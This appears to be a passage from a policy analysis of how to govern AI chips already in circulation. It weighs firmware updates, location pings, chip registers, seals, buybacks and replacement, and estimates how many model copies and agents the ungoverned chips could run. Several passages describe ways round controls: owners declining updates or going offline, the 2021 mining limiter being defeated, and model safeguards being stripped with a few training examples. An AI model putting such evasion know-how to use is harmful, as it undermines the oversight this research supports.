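|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51 | 2.5 | 9.8 |
| Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips at the five largest owners | About 45% | 28 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| All Hopper and Blackwell chips | About 63% | 19 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
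| Every chip at the five largest owners | 71% | 15 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Only the approach in the first row is possible today, because nobody has a working retrofit that restricts models. The 45% is a rough estimate, calculated by subtracting Google's TPUs, Amazon's own chips and some AMD processors from the five companies' share of all compute.

If sales keep growing fast, even the largest retrofit in the table saves little more than a year, since new chips soon outnumber the old ones anyway. If sales level off, it saves almost eight years. The retrofit reduces the ungoverned remainder by the same amount in both cases.

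### Firmware and driver updates

A firmware update is the fastest option. Engineers could write simple firmware in a month or two, and distributing it costs almost nothing per chip. The update would mainly work on Hopper and newer Nvidia chips, which already have the security features it needs. Nvidia would have to sign the firmware, and each owner would have to install it.

The difficulty depends on what the update does. Reporting a location is fairly simple:

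1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it straight back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Several servers together narrow down the area.

The chip only has to prove its identity and answer quickly, and the server does the rest. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that software alone could do this. It estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million, not including the cost of investigating chips that fail the check.

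Restricting which models a chip can run is much harder. On a GPU, approved and forbidden models both run as long series of multiplications. A list of forbidden files would soon be out of date, because compressing a model or training it further produces a different file. The firmware could instead allow only approved software, but then every researcher and film studio using the chip would need approval for ordinary programs. Mistakes would also do more damage, because a model check that fails by mistake stops the owner's work, while a mistaken location failure only requires an official to make some enquiries.

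Owners can decline either kind of update. Signed firmware and rollback protection limit which versions owners can install, but don't force them to install a new one. A server with no internet connection can't answer a ping, and it can keep running any model already copied onto it.

Nvidia could press owners to install the update by making new drivers or warranty repairs conditional on it. This would work on companies that need new software to run new models, but not on someone content with an old model and an old driver.

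If an owner refuses location reporting, the regulator can notice because the chip sends no reports. The regulator can't tell whether the owner has unplugged, broken or moved the chip, but if the chip is on a list, the regulator can go and ask. The regulator can't detect that an owner has refused a model restriction unless the chip must also report which firmware it runs.

### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies

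The closest existing programme is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's free monitoring software for datacenters. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that the software was opt-in, which limited its use against smugglers. But on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. These companies will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls.

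Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs at the time of the announcement, about 0.6% of the around 16 million Nvidia has probably sold. The software supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. TechRound, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia was also looking at ways to extend its location checks to Hopper and Ampere.

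Nvidia has not given a start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the company also hasn't specified which generations the requirement covers or what happens to an operator that refuses. The most important open question for the ungoverned stock is whether operators must enrol the chips they already own.

Nvidia's main leverage is future supply. A neocloud that wants Vera Rubin chips next year will probably enrol its H100s too if Nvidia insists, but one that has stopped buying has much less reason to comply. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) expects Nvidia's wider compliance changes to matter particularly for its partners in Southeast Asia.

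Enrolment makes later steps easier, because Nvidia would know where the GPU is and who operates it, but it doesn't limit which models the GPU can run.

### How well location checks work

Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET compared five ways to locate an exported chip: visiting it, having the owner mail it in, inspecting it by video, using inventory software, and using geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four requirements.

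The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare those two methods, estimating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. A summary on CSET's *export controls* page concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections.

The ten million scenarios all come from the same model, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The ranking holds across a wide range of assumptions about costs and smuggling, but we can't use the scenarios to determine how many smugglers would give up, which Feldgoise calls unknowable.

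Pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, which relays another outlet's account of the CSET work. That distance adds only about a third of a millisecond to the round trip in optical fibre, so a ping can't reliably distinguish two datacenters in the same city. It also can't show who is renting the chip from abroad, and a well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't.

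Inspections may be the better choice for the oldest chips, despite CSET's result. An A100 without finished attestation, or any server that its owner keeps offline, can't return a trustworthy response to a ping, so someone has to check it in person.

### Registering existing chips

Any of these checks works better with a list of chips. At present BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

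Aarne and Petrie, who helped develop the flexHEG design for new chips, propose that governments take a census of existing AI chips, register them, and recall some for retrofit. Recalling only some is sensible because a retrofit is most useful on chips that are powerful and likely to last. Registered chips that aren't retrofitted would still lack governance features, but inspectors could check that nobody had moved them or combined them into a larger cluster.

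A register could cover any datacenter chip, including the TPUs and AMD chips that Nvidia's firmware can't reach. Manufacturers would supply serial numbers and sales records, server companies and resellers would say where each chip went, and owners would confirm what they have. The five largest owners would mostly need to hand over inventories they already keep.

The smaller owners are more work, though perhaps less than expected. They hold 15 million H100e, which is about 10 million chips, or around 1.2 million eight-chip servers. If an inspector could check 50 servers a day, a hundred inspectors could check them all in about a year, not counting travel. The main difficulty is finding undeclared servers.

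If registration failed, there would be a gap between sales and registrations, but it would be hard to interpret because some chips would have left service. Suppose Nvidia sold a million chips of one model four years ago and owners register 750,000. On the middle survival curve, the other 250,000 have left service, while on the high curve, almost all of them still work and someone is hiding them. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by requiring owners to hand in dead chips, but that would not account for chips thrown away before the rule began.

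Controlling older chips also requires a reliable way to identify each one. Ping-based checks use secret keys stored on the chip, which someone with physical access might be able to extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method recognised up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. A register of millions would be a much harder test, because even one error per 10,000 chips would produce 1,000 wrong matches among 10 million.

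A census of gaming cards would be almost impossible. Sales records usually trace a card only as far as a shop, and even the cards with 24 GB or more of memory number 4 to 10 million.

### What the Chip Security Act would reach

The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would give the US government some of the powers a register needs. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), and its supporters have since tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by October 2026.

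On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott approved adding three export-control bills to the package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed and that the text could come out within days. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three bills, since it was among the three under consideration in mid-November.

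The act would cover only some of the chips already exported. The version Huizenga offered in June for the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), requires a "chip security mechanism" when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An H100 that has been in a Malaysian datacenter since 2024 wouldn't need one while it stays with the same owner, but it might need one if the owner sold it to another Malaysian company.

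The same text lets the Commerce Department verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and keep a record of each chip's location and user. This power does cover chips exported earlier, but the department doesn't have to use it. Rehman criticises this because the records could later help verify a treaty.

Several exclusions limit its value for a rule about models:

- The requirements don't apply to chips in the United States, which has about 72% of the world's AI compute.
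- They don't cover chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for AI datacenters, so gaming cards are exempt.
- Nothing in the text directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence or anything else that might hinder how a chip works.
- Nothing directs it to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

The act therefore concerns at most the roughly 14 million H100e outside the United States, some of which are in China or were made there. Beijing is unlikely to help. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its objections in July.

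The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately answered "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing. If the department allows it, a company can comply through on-site audits or signed declarations instead of pings.

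The original bill gave the department 180 days to impose the requirement, and the later versions give it a year. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that governments could implement in about that time. If Congress passes the act this month, the requirement would start by December 2027, when the world may have two and a half times as much AI compute as it does now.

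### Adding tamper-evident hardware

Inspectors could also seal server cases so that opening them leaves visible damage, or install devices that record traffic between the servers and the network. These methods don't depend on the chip's own security features, so they could cover A100s, TPUs and AMD chips as well as recent Nvidia ones.

Fitting a device to machines already in use would take longer than adding one to new circuit boards, because a technician would have to visit each machine. If the device and the visit together cost $2,000 per server (an assumption, since nobody has published a price), equipping the smaller owners' 1.2 million servers would cost about $2.4 billion. Taking a server with eight H100s offline for a day would cost its owner roughly another $530 in lost rental income.

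Owners have to let in the technicians and, later, the inspectors who check the seals. A broken seal or a device that stops responding would show that something had happened, but perhaps only weeks later, and it wouldn't show what the owner had done with the chips in the meantime. These measures therefore suit owners who would lose a lot if they were caught.

They also suit large sites best. Heim's (2025) overview of AI verification covers only development and deployment that use thousands of high-end chips. A network device can reveal that a thousand servers are working together on one model, but it would have hardly any traffic to record from a single offline server running GLM-5.3.

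### Recall and buyback

In a recall, owners return chips to the manufacturer, which retrofits or destroys them. Unless the law requires returns, owners will want payment, so second-hand prices give a rough idea of the cost.

| Chips | Number | Price assumed | Cost of buying them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere datacenter chips | About 1 million | $2,000–9,500 each | $2–9.5 billion |
| Hopper chips outside China | About 4 million | $16,000–27,000 each | $64–108 billion |
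| All datacenter compute outside the five largest owners | 15 million H100e | $16,000–27,000 per H100e | $240–405 billion |
| Gaming cards with at least 24 GB | 4–10 million | $1,000–2,000 each | $4–20 billion |

The gaming-card price is an assumption, and most of the other prices are asking prices. The Ampere row counts every card as an A100 and makes no allowance for cards that have already failed. The third row overlaps with the second because it includes the Hopper chips held by smaller owners.

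A real programme would cost more. As it bought chips, the remaining ones would become scarcer and more expensive. Some owners would refuse to sell at the market price, particularly those who wanted their chips because they were unrestricted.

The oldest chips are the best value to buy back if the aim is to reduce the number of machines that can hold a large model. An 80 GB A100 costs about $90 to $120 per gigabyte of memory, and an H100 module about $275 to $340. At those prices, $1 billion would buy 105,000 to 143,000 A100s, enough for at least 13,000 eight-GPU servers, but only 37,000 to 45,000 H100 modules.

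Buying back gaming cards makes little sense while new ones remain exempt. At the forecast rate of sales, manufacturers could replace 7 million high-memory cards in about four to nine years, and many owners would spend the money on a newer card. Datacenter owners could instead receive a credit that can only be spent on a restricted chip, which would let them keep the computing power they had.

The number of chips handed in would be a poor measure of a buyback's success, because owners would first offer chips that were broken or that they had planned to scrap. The buyer would have to test each chip and pay only for those that worked. Better signs that the buyback was going badly would be a rising price for unrestricted chips elsewhere, or many working chips disappearing from the register without being handed in.

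### Replacing the largest datacenters' chips first

The slowest option is to require the biggest owners to remove their unrestricted chips as restricted ones become available. Only a few companies would have to cooperate, and together they own about 36 million H100e. But replacing all of that compute would take nearly half of what the industry is likely to sell in 2027, if growth continues. At the price of a new B300, about $17,000 per H100e, the replacement would cost roughly $610 billion.

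Companies would resist giving up that much growth. A deadline several years away would cost less, because many chips will be uneconomic to run by then.

Where the removed chips go matters more than how fast they are removed. If the five companies sold them all, smaller owners' ungoverned compute would rise from 15 million to 51 million H100e. The rule would have moved chips away from the owners a regulator can most easily supervise. The companies would therefore have to retrofit or destroy the chips, with inspectors matching serial numbers against the register. If the process failed, chips recorded as destroyed would turn up on the second-hand market.

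A firmware update may be a better first step for these owners. It could cover their Hopper and Blackwell chips in months, and only hardware that can't take the update would need to be replaced.

### The 2021 mining limiter

Nvidia has restricted gaming cards once before, but it didn't restrict the ones it had already sold. In early 2021, people were buying so many graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, that gamers had trouble finding them. That February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its Ethereum mining speed. The driver checked for the pattern of calculations typical of Ethereum mining, and checks between the driver, the firmware and the chip were supposed to stop owners from removing the limit.

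In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate". Older versions kept their full speed, so two cards with the same name and almost the same hardware could mine at very different speeds. Nvidia said it would not limit GPUs it had already sold. The RTX 3090, which had the most memory, never got the limiter.

In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lifted the mining limit on some RTX 3060s. Developers of mining software recovered part of the lost speed later that year and all of it by May 2022, about 15 months after the first limited card went on sale. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining, which removed the reason for the limit. Nvidia reportedly dropped it from its drivers the next month.

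A manufacturer can restrict new gaming cards within months when it wants to. But Nvidia's restriction targeted Ethereum mining, a single well-known calculation with a recognisable pattern, and only had to make mining unprofitable. Halving the speed of a forbidden language model would hardly matter to someone determined to run it.

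## Judging whether the uncovered remainder matters

Nobody can yet retrofit a chip to restrict which models it runs, so a rule that covers only new chips would leave tens of millions of H100e in existing chips that can run any model. Whether that matters depends on who uses those chips. A criminal group needs a few GPUs, while a company competing with the leading AI developers may need millions.

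### From compute to copies and agents

A copy here means one set of a model's parameters, loaded and ready to run. The conversion has three steps:

1. Take the ungoverned remainder. If a rule starts at the end of 2026 and every new chip complies, the middle survival curve leaves 14 million H100e after five years and 0.4 million after eight.
2. Divide by the hardware for one copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on eight B300s (20 H100e), sixteen H200s (16) or twenty-four H100s (24), so 20 H100e is a fair average. GLM-5.3 needs about half as much.
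3. Multiply the remainder by the number of agents that each H100e can serve, because one copy can work for many users at once.

The third step relies on Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The test replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns and counts how many agents a system can run at once while keeping each fast enough for ordinary users. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that an H200 served 1.4 agents and a GB300 served 57.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Per H100e, that is 1.4 agents for the H200 and about 23 for the GB300.

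| Years after the start | Survival curve | Remainder (H100e) | Copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Copies of GLM-5.3 | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Low | 2 million | 100,000 | 200,000 | 3–45 million |
| 5 | Middle | 14 million | 700,000 | 1.4 million | 20–320 million |
| 5 | High | 48 million | 2.4 million | 4.8 million | 67 million–1.1 billion |
| 8 | Low | About 6,000 | 300 | 600 | 8,000–130,000 |
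| 8 | Middle | 0.4 million | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.6–9 million |
| 8 | High | 26 million | 1.3 million | 2.6 million | 36–590 million |

Hopper chips will be only about a tenth of the stock at the end of 2026, so the lower agent figures are probably too low. The upper figures assume every chip performs like a GB300 in a complete rack with well-tuned software. About a third of the stock comes from makers other than Nvidia, and some of those chips may never get software for these models.

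Another way to measure the remainder is by how much text it could generate. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s, running the roughly 1-trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6, could generate between 0.5 billion output tokens a second in long agent sessions and 20 billion for short questions. Scaled to 14 million H100e, the range is 0.8 billion to 33 billion. Epoch AI puts Google's output across all its products at roughly 130 million tokens a second, so even the low end is about six times Google's output. With a model three times as large, the low end would still be about twice Google's output.

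### Who the rule would constrain

The next table applies the same agent test to the two larger users. Its power figures are double the chips' own consumption, because Epoch AI estimates that a datacenter draws about twice its chips' rated power.

| User | Hardware needed | H100e | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group running one copy of GLM-5.3 | 8 H200s | 8 | About 10 kilowatts |
| An organisation running 5,000 agents | 87 GB300s to 3,600 H200s | 220–3,600 | 0.2–4 megawatts |
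| A state or company running 5 million agents | 87,000 GB300s to 3.6 million H200s | 220,000–3.6 million | 160–3,800 megawatts |

If compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, about 42 million H100e will remain ungoverned when coverage reaches 90%, and 23 million when it reaches 99%. With flat sales, about 21 million and 2.4 million would remain. Any of these amounts would supply a huge number of small groups and thousands of organisations. A rule with 99% coverage would therefore still leave enough chips for both, although it might raise the price of old chips.

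Even 5 million agents could run on the uncovered chips in nearly every case. The only exception is 99% coverage with flat sales, if the surviving chips perform no better than H200s. A company trying to assemble such a system would have difficulty buying and powering around 1,200 racks of GB300s without anyone noticing. A state that already owns the chips when the rule begins doesn't have that problem. If China still has about 10% of the world's compute at the end of 2026, it will hold around 5 million H100e.

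High coverage limits who can compete at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used between 1 and 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 5% to 12% of the world total. At 90% coverage, someone who gathered most of the ungoverned chips could just about match that share, but at 99% coverage even all of the ungoverned chips would be too few, since they would make up only 1% of the total.

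### The case for governing only new chips

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, accepts that existing chips will run outside any rule for years but doesn't think this makes governance futile. Gomes writes that governance "must govern the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem". The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals and the phase-out of leaded petrol both allowed several years of transition while setting stricter standards for new production. Similarly, the ungoverned share of compute would shrink as restricted chips spread.

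The argument is stronger if the most capable uses also need new chips, and there is good evidence that they do. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as an H200 server when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much when running the larger Kimi K3. At high speeds, its Vera Rubin racks produce up to 30 times as much as the GB300 racks. These figures are the seller's best cases, but Li also found that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its raw compute. Counting old chips in H100e therefore overstates how well they can compete.

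Gomes's proposed rules also suit this approach. They would require signed records of large training runs, tie the strongest models to approved installations, and make chips report their compliance periodically, but they would not stop a chip from running a particular open model. O'Gara and colleagues also want rules to focus on a handful of frontier developers.

The comparison with ozone and lead works less well for misuse. Ozone-depleting chemicals and lead do harm roughly in proportion to the amount released, so a shrinking stock of old equipment does less and less damage. With AI, a single server might be enough for a serious attack. An old GPU, unlike an old refrigerator, can also become more dangerous over time, because it can run better models as developers release them.

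### The case that a few old chips are enough

A used machine that can hold GLM-5.3 costs about $71,000 to $91,000. The model's built-in safeguards are unlikely to stop the machine's owner from misusing the model. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for under $0.20. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar result with a few dozen examples and a few minutes of training.

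GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox are direct evidence of what such a model can do, although they took place in a controlled test (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*) and real attackers would face further obstacles. Even so, O'Gara and colleagues focused on frontier developers partly because of evidence, now out of date for cyberattacks, that the models of early 2025 gave attackers little help with large-scale harm.

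Running a model of a given ability takes less and less hardware. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which accounts for only a factor of two. Most of the remaining 140-fold drop probably came from smaller models and better software, and many of those improvements also help people with old chips.

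Suppose the hardware needed to match Kimi K3.1 Pro halves every year, while the hardware needed to run each year's best open model doubles. Both rates are assumptions, though recent changes have been faster. At these rates, the middle survival curve gives very different results under the fixed bar (matching Kimi K3.1 Pro) and the moving bar (running each year's best open model).

| Years after the start | Remainder (million H100e) | Copies that meet the fixed bar | Copies that meet the moving bar |
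|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| 5 | 14 | 22 million | 22,000 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 5 million | 80 |

After eight years, more than 99% of the old compute is gone, but the rest could run twice as many copies of a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro as the whole stock could on the first day. People who worry about small groups are assuming this kind of fixed bar. If the bar moves instead, the old chips are almost useless, and people who think that governing new compute is enough are assuming that it does.

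The choice between them depends largely on whether defence improves quickly enough to make an old capability harmless, as Aarne and Petrie expect. That seems plausible for finding software flaws, but the Firefox attacks exploited the delay between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers, and a better model doesn't help a user who hasn't installed the update. A capability that helped someone make a biological weapon would be harder to neutralise, because the defence would need vaccines, equipment and time as well as software.

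So far, there is little sign of widespread harm to individuals. Polls that Epoch AI ran with the polling firm Ipsos in June and September 2026 detected no increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short period, and polls of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and reveal little about a rare but disastrous attack.

Ansari cites a warning that lowering compute thresholds enough to block attacks by miniaturised models would disrupt a lot of legitimate academic and business work. The fixed bar may be the right way to measure the danger even if chip restrictions aren't the best way to reduce it.

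### Power, speed and scattered machines

Power costs mostly limit large users. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 5 million agents would cost about $2.7 billion a year on H200s, compared with $110 million on GB300s. A company with access to new chips would have a strong reason to use them. But a small group running one H200 server would pay less than a dollar an hour for electricity.

An eight-GPU H200 server also supports only about 11 agents, or 1.4 per chip, partly because long sessions take up so much memory. SemiAnalysis says the intermediate results of long conversations often have to move to slower memory or disks. Eleven agents could be plenty for a few people, though useless for a large online service. The real number may be higher, because Artificial Analysis' own staff configured the H200 system, while Nvidia tuned the GB300 one. Artificial Analysis says the H200 may have more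 room for improvement. A patient user could also run more agents by letting each one work more slowly.

Joining scattered machines is difficult for some purposes, but running thousands of agents doesn't require it. Each server can hold its own copy of the model and exchange only text with the others. A thousand H200 servers in a thousand buildings could run about 11,000 agents this way over ordinary internet connections.

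Running a model is harder when no single site can hold it. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 73 RTX 4090s, and every token would have to pass through all of them. If the cards were in separate homes, and assuming each transfer took 20 milliseconds, the transfers alone would take about 1.5 seconds per token, or 24 minutes for a 1,000-token answer. The cards could process many answers at once, so total output might be reasonable, but one owner switching off a computer could halt them all. Putting the cards in one building avoids most of these problems. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have already connected large numbers of gaming cards to train models, in breach of Nvidia's terms.

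Training a model across scattered machines is harder than running one, though the methods are improving. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and that one of these projects synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 280 times that size. Aarne and Petrie think that training frontier models on large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible, but this is a judgement, and Ansari's sources leave open how far the newer methods can scale. A group that wants to misuse an open model can also adapt an existing one instead of training from scratch. Ansari cites an estimate that this typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

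### Reducing unaccounted chips to the level of gaming cards

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a census could reduce unaccounted datacenter compute to a level comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. Whether this is realistic depends on which consumer chips they mean.

| Consumer chips in the comparison | Their compute (million H100e) | Share of datacenter compute the census must find |
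|---|---|---|
| All gaming cards | 9–15 | 71–82% |
| Gaming cards with at least 24 GB | 1–3 | 94–98% |

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners hold 71% of compute, so their inventories alone would almost meet the looser target. Gaming cards with at least 24 GB of memory are a fairer comparison, because most other gaming cards can't hold a strong model. To meet the target based on those cards, the census would also have to find 80% to 93% of everyone else's chips.

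That would be very difficult without China, whose roughly 5 million H100e already exceed the stricter target. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a census could hardly prove that no secret government datacenters exist, since a government can press companies to falsify their records. The number of missing chips might fall as they age. On the middle survival curve, 5 million H100e would drop to about 1.4 million in five years, but on the high curve nearly all of them would still work.

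Gaming cards would also be less useful for running large models than datacenter servers with the same total compute. Three million H100e in datacenter servers could hold about 300,000 copies of GLM-5.3, while no single gaming card has enough memory for one.

Finding a chip doesn't restrict its use, either. The inspections that Aarne and Petrie propose would let governments lower the permitted cluster size if small systems turned out to be more dangerous than expected. But the limit would have to be below eight H200s, the number in a single ordinary server, to stop people from running GLM-5.3.
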